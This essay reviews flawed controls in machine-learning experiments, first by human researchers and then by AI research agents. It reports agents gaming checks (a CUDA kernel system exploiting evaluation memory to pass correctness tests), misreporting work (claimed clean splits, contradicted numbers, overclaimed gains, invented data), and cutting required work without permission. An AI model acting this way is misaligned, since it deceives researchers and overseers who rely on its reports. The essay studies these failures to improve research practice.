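Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model during training or selection. Even with a sound baseline, it can spoil the comparison if one method exploits the leaked information better than the other. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage had affected 294 papers. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the papers, not the code.

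Their own case study was on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models vastly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all of them. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

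The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, notes that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. By May 2024 its list had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Among the reviews that report both how many papers they examined and how many had pitfalls, the share with pitfalls ranges from 15% in neuroimaging (18 of 122) to 100% in satellite imaging (17 of 17). Reviewers often choose a field because they suspect a problem there, so an average of these shares would mean little.

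### Has human practice improved?

Researchers share more code than they used to, but there is little sign that they tune their baselines better. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) finds that reproducibility in recommender research has clearly risen over the past decade, but the papers it examined still included baselines that researchers had not tuned or had handicapped by limiting their size. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of the field's reproducibility papers, reports better documentation but a continued reliance on a few datasets, algorithms and ways of testing. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) points out that popular evaluation programs can give significantly different results for the same algorithm, even one as simple as a popularity list. Differences in default settings sometimes exceed the improvements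 that papers claim.

The same pattern appears in language model training, where experiments are much more expensive. Several recent optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, were claimed to train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models of up to about half a billion parameters, then extrapolated the settings to a model with 1.2 billion. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times on the largest model. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from a published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which is enough to account for a claimed doubling.

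Giving both arms the same settings would not have solved this. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, one of the alternatives, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value puts at least one at a disadvantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline needs and recommends comparable tuning budgets for all methods. Even careful audits can produce different rankings, as a parallel study did for some of the leading alternatives. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute the difference largely to that study's smaller batches.

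Chandak and colleagues found that the starting model had been scored too low in work claiming that random rewards improve a model's mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a second problem with this claim: the Qwen2.5 models showed signs of having seen common mathematics benchmarks during their original training. On a new dataset without such leakage, only correct rewards produced steady gains beyond what the starting model could do.

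Rerunning a paper's code would not necessarily have caught any of this. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce 133 results from conference papers. For 68 of them, a full reproduction would have taken more time or resources than the audit had. Of the 133, 48 ran successfully, and only three of those had mismatched or incomplete outputs that required action from the papers' authors. This suggests that the printed numbers are often accurate, but an undertuned baseline will give the same low score each time it is rerun.

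*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined 101 experiments published between 2019 and 2023 and found that citation counts did not indicate quality. Journal papers had fewer problems than conference papers, but even prestigious journals published papers with problems.

It is unclear whether broken baselines have become rarer, because none of the audits reports their rate by year. Several audits did apply the same criteria to papers from different years. In one of them, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce a larger share of the later papers, but they sampled only 18 papers.

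### What rate should agents be compared with?

There is no general human error rate to compare with the failure rates of agents. The best figure is probably the 46% of winning fluid-mechanics papers that broke only the equal-accuracy rule, but it comes from one specialised field and from papers published by early 2023. It is also too high as an estimate for all human experiments because it leaves out unpublished ones, whereas an audit of agents may include every run. However, human audits that rely on the text of papers miss bugs in the code, while an auditor of agents often has the complete run records.

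These biases work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. A fair comparison would need the same auditors to apply the same rules to human and agent experiments on the same tasks, with full records of both. Until someone does this, a high rate of broken controls in agent experiments can't show that agents are worse than people, since the human rate is also high in some fields.

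## Which broken controls have been documented in work by AI agents?

Most accounts of broken controls in agents' experiments are case studies by people who built a research agent, tested someone else's, or used one in their own projects. These cases show that a failure can occur and how it happens, but not how often, because they aren't a random sample and people are more likely to write up a striking failure than an uneventful run.

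### A baseline that never received a reward

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to turn a research idea into a finished machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the ideas, planned the experiments and evaluated the output, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed, one because of a badly broken control.

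That experiment tested a change to Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a simulation of its surroundings, called a world model, and practises inside it. Dreamer's world model learns partly by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The agents proposed making it reconstruct a pretrained vision model's representations of those images instead, so that it would spend less capacity on irrelevant visual detail. The control was ordinary Dreamer. The test task was to swing a pole upright by moving a cart, and a working Dreamer should have come close to the established scores.

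The Dreamer baseline scored about 95% below the results it was compared with. Claude Code had rewritten Dreamer for a different programming library, and the new version used a placeholder reward of zero instead of the task's real rewards. Dreamer's critic, which predicts future reward, therefore had nothing to learn, and the component that chooses actions had no signal to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The world model kept learning, but training of the action-choosing component became unstable and the plots showed zeros.

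The zeros presumably also explain the reported mean absolute error of zero. Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true values, so if every true reward is zero, a model that always predicts zero has no error. The agents announced that the hypothesis was "successfully validated" because the new method matched the baseline.

Two arms that both fail will match. If the established score is set to 100, the baseline scored about 5, and a method that matches it also scores about 5. Splitting the reported gain into the true gain and the defect in the control gives

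0 = (5 − 100) + (100 − 5) = −95 + 95

so the method was far worse than a working Dreamer, and the broken control hid the whole difference.

Even with the rewards restored, the experiment would not have tested Dreamer or the proposed replacement. The plan was to train on a fixed set of images recorded while the cart moved at random, but Dreamer needs to collect new data as it improves. Random movements rarely bring the pole upright, so the recordings probably contained few of the situations that matter most. They also joined the end of one attempt to the start of the next, which taught the world model transitions that cannot happen. In the arm testing the replacement, a misplaced `.detach()`, a PyTorch command that stops a loss from influencing earlier parts of a network, prevented the new loss from training the intended component.

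A separate evaluation agent caught the failure. It compared the baseline with established benchmarks, rated the implementation's fidelity "Low" and concluded that the setup could not test the hypothesis. But Trehan and Chopra found that evaluation was unreliable when it relied on report files written during the experiment. In those cases, the models picked up the positive headlines and ignored obvious failures, which the raw logs would have shown.

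### The other three attempts

Another of the four attempts failed because its test was too easy. The hypothesis was that a new planning method would avoid disasters better than a baseline in FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. Both arms had a disaster rate of 0.0, so the comparison could not show whether the new method was better. Claude Code had also replaced the method's core search procedure with a simpler technique after training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so even a harder game would not have tested the proposed method. The evaluation agent noticed both problems. The experiment also used only one random seed.

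In the third failure, an attempt to train agents to play the card game Hanabi with unfamiliar partners never produced a usable comparison. Claude Code kept returning to an outdated library even after being told to use another, and the complex method ended up as a single, simplified file.

The successful attempt led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper tested whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, can detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The detector missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreaks, and simpler baselines beat it.

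That result could come from a poor implementation of semantic entropy but not from an undertuned baseline, which would have made semantic entropy look better. One of the conference's AI reviewers pointed out that the agents' version of semantic entropy differed from the standard one, and the paper limits its conclusion to the version the agents used. Even in this attempt, some of the output was degenerate, and no agent flagged it until a human intervened.

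### A baseline that nobody reran

Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist in 2024 as a system that automates research from the idea to the written paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked the AI Scientist to find ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it a simple recommendation program, a small set of film ratings and two starting ideas.

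One of these ideas concerned cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by training it several times and testing it on a different part of the data each time. The standard method, k-fold cross-validation, fixes the number of parts in advance. E-fold cross-validation sets the number, e, during the run to save computation. The AI Scientist planned to try values of e from 2 to 5. The control should have been a fresh k-fold run on the same model and data.

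The program kept e at 2 throughout and never reran the k-fold baseline, yet the results made e-fold look superior. Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible because e-fold can save energy but can't improve performance. That is slightly too strong, since an estimate from two folds is noisy and may be better by luck. A lucky result would still not be evidence for e-fold, which only changes how one measures a model. The system had five rounds to edit the program. It added 818 characters in the first round and the program's length didn't change after that, so it probably never corrected the mistake.

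In another experiment, the AI Scientist reported developing an energy-efficient algorithm, though training time had fallen only from 116 to 115 seconds and memory use had risen. A difference of less than 1% can easily arise between two runs of an unchanged program, and repeating the baseline a few times would have shown whether this one was due to such variation. The AI Scientist did not discuss in its manuscript whether the time saving was significant or how the extra memory use affected its claim.

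Five of the system's twelve experiments failed with coding errors. It wrote papers on the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. Its built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, but this is weak evidence that it could recognise bad experiments, because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Some of its criticisms were fair, such as its objection to the use of a single small dataset, but it identified none of the serious faults that Beel and colleagues found. The reviewer worked from the text of each paper and could not interpret figures or tables. The human evaluators had the code and knew what e-fold can and can't do.

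### Speedups over a faulty reference

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes and improves kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Lange, Prasad and colleagues tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 operations written in PyTorch (*The AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). They reported that 186 of its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's own version, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those 186, and that some operations ran at least 50 times faster.

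The PyTorch version was the control for both speed and correctness. Its output defined the correct answer, and speedup is its running time divided by the kernel's. A kernel that skips most of the work will therefore have a very large speedup if it passes the correctness check.

A Twitter user called @main_horse helped test the kernels and found that the system had discovered a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of tests for AI agents, describes one way such an exploit can work. KernelBench ran the reference first and the generated kernel second, so the kernel could pick up the reference's results and return them as its own, which would make the two outputs match.

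The search procedure made this worse. In each round, the system showed its language models up to five of the best kernels that had passed the check and asked for faster ones. An exploit that produces a huge speedup is likely to be among those examples and to be copied, so a rare loophole can dominate the best results. Lange, Prasad and colleagues had checked their top kernels for accuracy and obvious tricks but missed this exploit, which an outsider found.

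Sakana broadened its correction within days. The paper, whose abstract still gives the original speedups, credits the outside user and reports the exploit in "a small percentage of cases". A later company statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a Hackster news article, changed this to "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks.

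Seven months later, a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reported an average speedup of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. They list 88 such tasks, 74 of them with an inefficient PyTorch version. The exact count is debatable, because a language model decided which PyTorch versions were inefficient. If both figures are plain averages over tasks, the 88 contaminated tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2 times.

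One of the tasks is to multiply a matrix B by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The difference between the slow control and a fair one comes down to a line of PyTorch:

```
slow control:  torch.diag(a) @ B
fair control:  a.unsqueeze(1) * B
```

The control builds the full N×N diagonal matrix and multiplies it, zeros included, by a matrix B with M columns. This takes N²M multiplications, while scaling each row of B directly takes only NM. The generated kernel scaled the rows and ran 51 times faster than the control. The kernel is correct, although Lange, Sun and colleagues include it among their examples of cheating. The fault is in the control, and most of the speedup would probably disappear if the control also scaled the rows, which is a one-line change.

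Another task applies a 3D convolution, averages the result over its channels and then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

After the averaging, each list contains only one number, so that number's share is always 1 and the final output is the same constant, whatever the convolution produced. The generated kernel hardcoded the 1 and ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can leave them out. Comparing outputs could not have distinguished this kernel from one that computed the convolution.

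The original paper reported speedups of 50 times or more for some operations, including diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions. Its median speedup of 1.52 is harder to judge, because a few absurd speedups would hardly move a median, but slow baselines in more than a third of the tasks could. The 1.49 figure can't be used as a corrected median because it is an average from a different system.

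### A clean split with the same recordings on both sides

The fault can also lie in the test data. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes using an autonomous research program to build SetScope, a tool that uses audio from a concert by the rock band Goose to identify the song being played. The program proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, and chose what to investigate next without requiring approval.

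One experiment trained a classifier to decide whether two recordings were performances of the same song. Meiklejohn had told the program to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the program had made pairs of recordings first and then divided the pairs at random:

```
training:  (A, B)
test:      (A, C)
```

No pair appeared in both the training and test sets, but recording A did. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising a performance from its training data, without learning what makes two performances the same song.

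Splitting pairs at random makes this almost unavoidable. Suppose each recording appears in ten pairs and 80% of the pairs go to training. A recording in a test pair is new to the classifier only if its other nine pairs also went to the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The report claimed a clean split, but almost every recording in the test pairs also appeared in training pairs. The classifier's performance fell after the split was corrected, though some useful signal remained.

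The program also built a detector for improvised passages. Where it lacked real musical boundaries, it treated the first and last 90 seconds of each track as composed and everything in between as improvised. Meiklejohn asked for a test on 44 performances not used to set the detector's thresholds. Six were too short to use. On the other 38, the detector repeatedly misclassified changes within composed passages as improvisation, and Meiklejohn abandoned this first body of work.

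The second one began with a written method intended to prevent a repeat. The method ruled out the 90-second boundaries and reserved five songs, with 25 recordings, for a single final test. The program's first implementation used the 90-second boundaries anyway. The program also opened four of the five reserved songs, which had 22 of the 25 recordings, while it was still choosing its method. A data file labeled the songs as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from reading them.

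Meiklejohn eventually discarded both bodies of work. A later inventory found 1,120 generated files from that work in shared storage, and a subsequent project had already loaded 131 of them when calculating a threshold. Removing those 131 files changed the threshold only slightly.

Meiklejohn has a PhD and years of research experience, and knew what a held-out test is for. The faults went uncaught because Meiklejohn relied on the program's reports, reasoning that a system isn't autonomous if someone must reconstruct every run by hand. Accounts of the earlier work were already on a public website when the second project stopped.

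### An F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal"

Staff at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, use agents daily. Its *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) describes several useful results from the company's agent, Scribe, but also warns that agents are biased toward optimism. It gives short examples of this bias rather than full experiments, so it is weaker evidence about any particular fault than the other cases.

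In one example, an agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of the sought items that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Whether an F1 of 0.5 is good depends on the data. If half the items should be flagged, flagging every item without examining it gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so a detector that scores 0.5 does worse than flagging everything. If only one item in a hundred should be flagged, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.02, and 0.5 would be a substantial result. The score means little without this control, which takes almost no time to compute.

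Other agents accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from an error in their own code. Some generated synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment. One agent could not download a dataset and proposed to draw the trend it expected to find, which would have guaranteed agreement with the hypothesis. Goodfire had some success using a second model as a critic. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcripts of a session with Claude Sonnet 4 and found an error in the experiment's code.

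### Who noticed, and from what

People found most of these faults, and they usually needed something other than the agent's written report:

| Case | What the agents reported | Who noticed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer baseline | Method matches the baseline | A separate evaluation agent | Established benchmark scores and the experiment's output |
| FrozenLake | A completed test | A separate evaluation agent | Disaster rates of 0.0 in both arms |
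| E-fold cross-validation | E-fold beats k-fold | Beel and colleagues | The code, and knowledge of what e-fold can do |
| AI CUDA Engineer, memory exploit | Large speedups | An outside user | Tests of the kernels |
| AI CUDA Engineer, contaminated tasks | Large speedups | Sakana's researchers, using METR's earlier criticism of the benchmark | The reference programs and their outputs |
| SetScope pairs | A clean split | Meiklejohn | The recordings on each side of the split |
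| Interpretability experiments | Signal or breakthrough | Goodfire's staff, sometimes a second model | Scores, code and transcripts |

Some of the faults took expertise to find. Only someone who knows what cross-validation does would realise that e-fold cross-validation can't make a recommender more accurate. Other faults took almost no expertise, because a short program can list the recordings on both sides of a split or report that two arms have identical scores.

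When an agent finds a broken control and fixes it before reporting, there is usually no case for anyone to write about, so the table can't show that agents never notice such faults. The agent in the load-forecasting experiment recognised that its LSTM was broken but left the headline in place.

Most of the faults also made the agent's work look better than it was. This may be partly because people check impressive results more often. Outsiders are likely to test code with a reported speedup of 100 times, but few people will check a null result, even if a broken control is hiding a real effect.

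Most of these systems ran on models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than current ones. Better models may well make fewer coding mistakes of the kind that broke the Dreamer baseline. But a better model would not by itself have fixed KernelBench's slow reference programs, which people wrote before the agent started work.

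## How often do agents report comparisons that their own records undermine, and why?

In one of the 800 runs in AutoResearchEval, the load-forecasting agent called its baseline broken and still opened its abstract with a 22.4% gain. Fei and colleagues audited all 800 runs and found that in 82.5% of them the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work, then reported its conclusion unrevised. That figure includes flaws anywhere in the study, and nobody appears to have published a rate for broken controls alone. Existing counts do show how often agents report results despite contrary evidence in their own files, and they help to test the competing explanations.

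### One hundred tasks and eight agents

Fei and colleagues started from 5,878 published papers and turned 100 of them into research tasks in seven scientific fields. The agent learns what researchers believed before the paper and which question remained open, but not what the paper found. Seventy tasks are open-ended, so the agent gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer to an answer. The other thirty have a measurable target, such as the best published score.

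Eight models attempted every task. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and four Chinese models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. All three American companies have since released stronger models. Each run had a four-hour limit and no human help, and took 92 steps on average. The agent had to form a hypothesis, search for earlier work, run the experiment, analyse it, write a paper and review that paper.

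Human experts read complete trajectories and sorted the faults they saw into 45 patterns. An automated judge, which agreed fairly well with the experts on a sample of 50 trajectories, then went through the code, logs, data and report of every run. It found 12,712 instances of the patterns, or about 16 per trajectory. These are some of the most common, along with the one that concerns baselines most directly:

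| Pattern | Share of trajectories | Relation to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found a serious flaw in its own work and left it | 82.5% | Any flaw, sometimes in a control |
| Overclaiming or hiding negative results | 78.1% | Any result |
| Circular validation | 69.0% | Tests that the method could hardly fail |
| Final check missed a fatal flaw | 62.8% | Any flaw, sometimes in a control |
| Conclusion ignored contrary evidence | 60.8% | Any evidence; includes the broken LSTM |
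| Missing strong baseline or ablation | 46.8% | Direct, but mainly about absent controls |

An ablation removes one component of a method to measure its contribution. The judge found this last pattern in 374 trajectories and flagged it with reservations in another 163. The clear cases ranged from 36 of 100 trajectories each for GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 to 64 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the study, had 47.

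Circular validation is a broader problem than broken controls. In one run, the agent was supposed to learn from noisy observations how a simulated weather-like system evolves. Its program already contained the equation that had generated the data, so its forecasts had an error of exactly zero, against 0.21 for the best published method. The published score may have been sound, but the comparison was worthless because only the agent's method had the equation.

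In 660 of the 800 trajectories, the agent diagnosed a flaw but did not correct it, and 374 trajectories lacked a strong baseline or ablation. At least 660 + 374 − 800 = 234 trajectories (29%) therefore had both problems. In those runs, the flaw that the agent diagnosed was not necessarily the missing baseline or ablation.

### Broken controls under several labels

The 46.8% isn't the rate of broken controls, because Fei and colleagues file such cases under several patterns. One of the clearest, filed under unvetted data, comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which modelled the amount of free zinc inside healthy and cancerous cells. Its report cited a normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar, but its simulated healthy cell, the control, had only 0.46 picomolar. The cancer states reached 294 and 602 picomolar, which the agent reported as 640-fold and 1,300-fold increases over the control.

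For a ratio, the true effect and the defect in the control multiply instead of adding:

reported ratio = (treated / working control) × (working control / observed control)

The larger increase, about 1,300-fold, combines the simulated cancer cell's excess zinc with the error in the control. If the healthy level is 10 picomolar, the cancer cell had about 60 times the normal amount of zinc, and the faulty control inflated that ratio by another factor of 22. If the healthy level is 100 picomolar, the two factors are about 6 and 217. The agent had already found the reference values that would have exposed the error.

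A second case appears under uncorrected self-diagnosis. Opus 4.8 studied a chemical process that can favour one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It calculated an energy difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol between the forms. Chemists convert such a difference, ΔΔ, into an enantiomeric excess, the share of one form minus the share of the other:

enantiomeric excess = tanh(ΔΔ / 2RT)

RT, the gas constant times the temperature, is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature, so 2.0 kcal/mol gives an excess of about 93%. The control, an otherwise identical model, gave exactly 0.0 kcal/mol and no excess.

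In its review, the agent noted that the control had to give zero. The program had used byte-identical molecular positions for the two forms, so their energies could not differ, whatever the chemistry. The agent also noted that single energies scattered by about 9 kcal/mol and that one random seed had given the wrong sign. It still kept the contrast between 2.0 and 0.0 in its conclusion and called the effect robust. The benchmark's automatic scorer compared this conclusion with the original paper's and gave it full marks.

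In the next two cases, the control was too weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro compared a new object detector with a standard one, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The standard detector scored 0.015 and the new one 0.150. A usable detector scores well above 0.5, so both had failed, but the agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement and argued that the relative comparison was the robust finding. Fei and colleagues count this as overclaiming.

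MiniMax-M3 reported that a model built from decision trees forecast energy use with an average error of 5.95%, against 48.79% for an LSTM. The trees had received the energy use of previous hours as an input. According to a comment in the agent's code, only the trees received it. The agent then found in its own analysis that the value from one hour earlier was the strongest predictor. This case is listed under missing baselines, although the baseline was present and the agent had withheld the most useful input from it.

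The missing-baselines label also covers a run with no faulty control. In that run, an agent spent its remaining effort improving a part of the task where it already beat the published score, and neglected the part that was lowering its average. The rate of broken controls could therefore be lower than 46.8%, because the label includes missing baselines, missing ablations and at least one unrelated fault, or higher, because many broken controls may have been given other labels.

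### How the study's design affects its rates

An automated checker normally rejected any audit in which the judge listed fewer than 28 separate issues. It also set a minimum for each stage of the research, including three issues for the agent's self-review. If an audit failed, the next attempt had to list at least five more issues. Every issue needed evidence such as a file name or an exact value, so the judge could not simply invent them. But a quota encourages a judge to include minor faults, so even a good study might have received a long list.

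The instructions to the agents probably raised the 82.5% as well. Each agent was told to reread its paper as a sceptical reviewer, append a review and name the single weakest point. It was not told to repair that point, though it was asked elsewhere for an honestly hedged conclusion if the evidence was weak. The judge was told to count a flaw as a problem if the agent named it but did not correct it, so an agent that named a serious weakness as instructed and stopped there would usually have counted as a failure. The figure is evidence that agents seldom did more than the instructions required, but not that they would ignore an instruction to fix the flaw.

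Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of uncorrected self-diagnosis, at 60 of 100 runs, while the other seven models ranged from 82 to 92. Its lower rate may only mean that it recorded fewer flaws, since it also omitted critical limitations in 79 runs, more than any other model.

Fei and colleagues have not published the judge's accuracy for each pattern, but they say they are less confident in patterns that require judging the agent's reasoning, including uncorrected self-diagnosis and missing baselines.

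### 135 papers on open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. In almost every case, a scientist with ties to a US national laboratory had co-written the original paper. These scientists proposed the follow-up and specified what a successful one had to include. The agents received these requirements in advance, including the rule that every number in their paper must trace to a log.

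The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against a list of integrity questions. A submission passed only if it passed every question in at least three of the four gradings. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. None met all of the scientists' other requirements either. The models differed greatly on integrity:

| Model | Passed the integrity check (of 15) | Numbers contradicted the evidence | Misreported baseline results |
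|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The most common fault, found in 90 of 135 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only 15 submissions (11%) misreported baselines.

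That 11% covers false statements about a baseline's results, so an honestly reported score from a broken baseline would not count. Separately, at least 69 submissions in the study, more than half, had baselines that did not meet the scientists' requirements for reproduction. This is probably the closest available figure to a rate of inadequate controls, but it is too broad, because such requirements can apply to an agent's record-keeping as well as the baseline's score, and an agent can openly admit that it missed them.

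The choice of judge affects the results more than the pass mark does. If submissions had needed to pass only 90% of the integrity questions, 31 would have passed instead of 21, all from the same three models. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 submissions, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. Both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some reassurance about the table, since the original judge gave the best result to its own model.

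### A baseline that missed its target and stayed in the paper

Two of the trajectories that Lee and colleagues describe, both from Opus 4.8, show how an agent can handle a disappointing comparison without lying about it. The first concerned a neural network that predicts a molecule's energy as a sum of terms, which should get steadily smaller. When they don't, the prediction is more likely to be wrong. The agent had to use this sign to find the kinds of molecules on which the network fails. It first had to rebuild the original network and show that the rebuilt network reached a required accuracy.

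The agent's version missed that level. After many more experiments, the agent wrote in the paper that it would treat the gap as "disclosed under-convergence" and use a robustness check to show that its conclusions did not depend on closing the gap. It later declared the paper finished. Disclosing the gap is much better than staying silent, since readers can then discount the result. But the agent was studying the network itself, so some of the failures it catalogued may come from poor training rather than from the original design.

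The second trajectory concerned autonomous experiments, in which a program chooses where to measure next. The agent's new selection method had to reconstruct five test functions faster than established methods, including a regular grid of measurements. On a three-dimensional function, the agent's analysis program classed the result as a regression. The agent noted that its method was not worse than one of the two main baselines, called the result "an honest non-win" and finalised the method. At the end, it acknowledged that it had missed the required speedup.

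The agent also misstated how many times it had run a baseline, a fixed grid. The protocol required ten runs per method, and the agent's log check showed only one for the grid. About 110 steps later, it wrote that every main method, including the grid, had ten. The error was harmless here because a fixed grid gives the same result each time. If the baseline's results had varied between runs, a reader would have mistaken the result of one run for an average of ten.

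Lee and colleagues inspected 64 trajectories from seven of the agents for behaviour of this kind. In 58, the agent accepted weak checks as proof that its work was complete or correct. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a worse solution. In 21, it reduced the required work without permission. The six trajectories in which the agent did not accept weak checks all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 in the sample. The researchers chose the three categories in advance and had an AI agent propose examples, which three people then checked, so the count could have missed other kinds of failure.

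### Other error rates

Silent failures are easier to measure in data analysis because many of its test questions have known answers. *Fail Loudly* (2026) tested DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. The agent gave a plausible but wrong answer without any warning on 405 tasks (38%) and no answer on another 84. RADAR, the paper's own system, adds checks during the analysis. It made 289 silent errors (27%) and gave no answer on 24 tasks. These figures cover every kind of wrong answer, not only faulty comparisons.

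The proportion is higher in an older test of complete research projects. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, MLR-Bench (2025) found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. The models in that test are now well out of date. The 80% figure also combines invented data with results from experiments that ran but could not support their conclusions, and these problems have different causes.

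Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate such causes by hand-checking 256 numerical claims from 18 papers submitted to *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In a comparison, this could mean that the score printed beside the baseline's name came from a different model. In this sample, a check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

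### Did the agents run out of time?

When an agent finds a broken baseline and leaves it, the simplest explanation is that it lacked the time to retrain. The agents in AutoResearchEval had four hours. Fei and colleagues did not compare failures with the time remaining, so they can't rule this out.

Limited budgets do explain some cases. MiniMax-M3 tried to reproduce a published method for guiding a robot's grip, but shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. Its version never succeeded, while the original succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. The agent listed these cuts as reasons for the gap but still declared the strong form of its hypothesis false. Fei and colleagues found plans that badly underestimated the time or computation needed in 9.9% of trajectories.

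Other agents stopped with nearly all their time left. One run of Qwen 3.7 Max ended after 65 seconds, having produced only a hypothesis. The load-forecasting agent could have added its persistence forecast in moments, and removing an unsupported claim from an abstract takes no computing.

*Into the Unknown* weakens the explanation further. Its agents had no time limit and could restart up to five times, so a lack of time can't be the main reason for the 114 failures in the study. Lee and colleagues also tested whether longer runs by the same agent scored better, using Somers' D, which is 1 if the longer run always scores higher and −1 if it always scores lower. For integrity, it was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18). However, harder problems may take longer and also produce worse papers, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

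### Did they know what a working control should look like?

An agent that doesn't know what a baseline normally scores has little reason to doubt a low score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, rebuilt a published method that estimates the time of day from gene activity. Its version predicted about 11:30 for every sample. Answers within two hours of the true time counted as correct, so a constant guess would be right about one time in six (four hours out of 24). The agent's version was right 16.7% of the time. The agent concluded that the method must depend on special features of biological data, rather than suspecting its own program.

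Missing knowledge does not explain the cases where the agent had the right reference value. The load-forecasting agent knew roughly what its LSTM should score, and the zinc report cited the correct range. Fei and colleagues found that in 33.9% of trajectories, agents retrieved relevant knowledge but did not use it in their experiments. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, reports that agents often recognise the relevant science but don't turn it into the right procedure.

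Ignorance seems to be less of a problem in better models. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) examined 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at physics research tasks and found that only a minority of failures came from wrong calculations, misunderstood concepts or missing facts. A major cause was a lack of physical intuition, including failure to identify the main source of error. Checking a control requires the same ability to identify which error matters most. A model may know a baseline's usual score and still not realise that a large shortfall matters more than anything else in its results.

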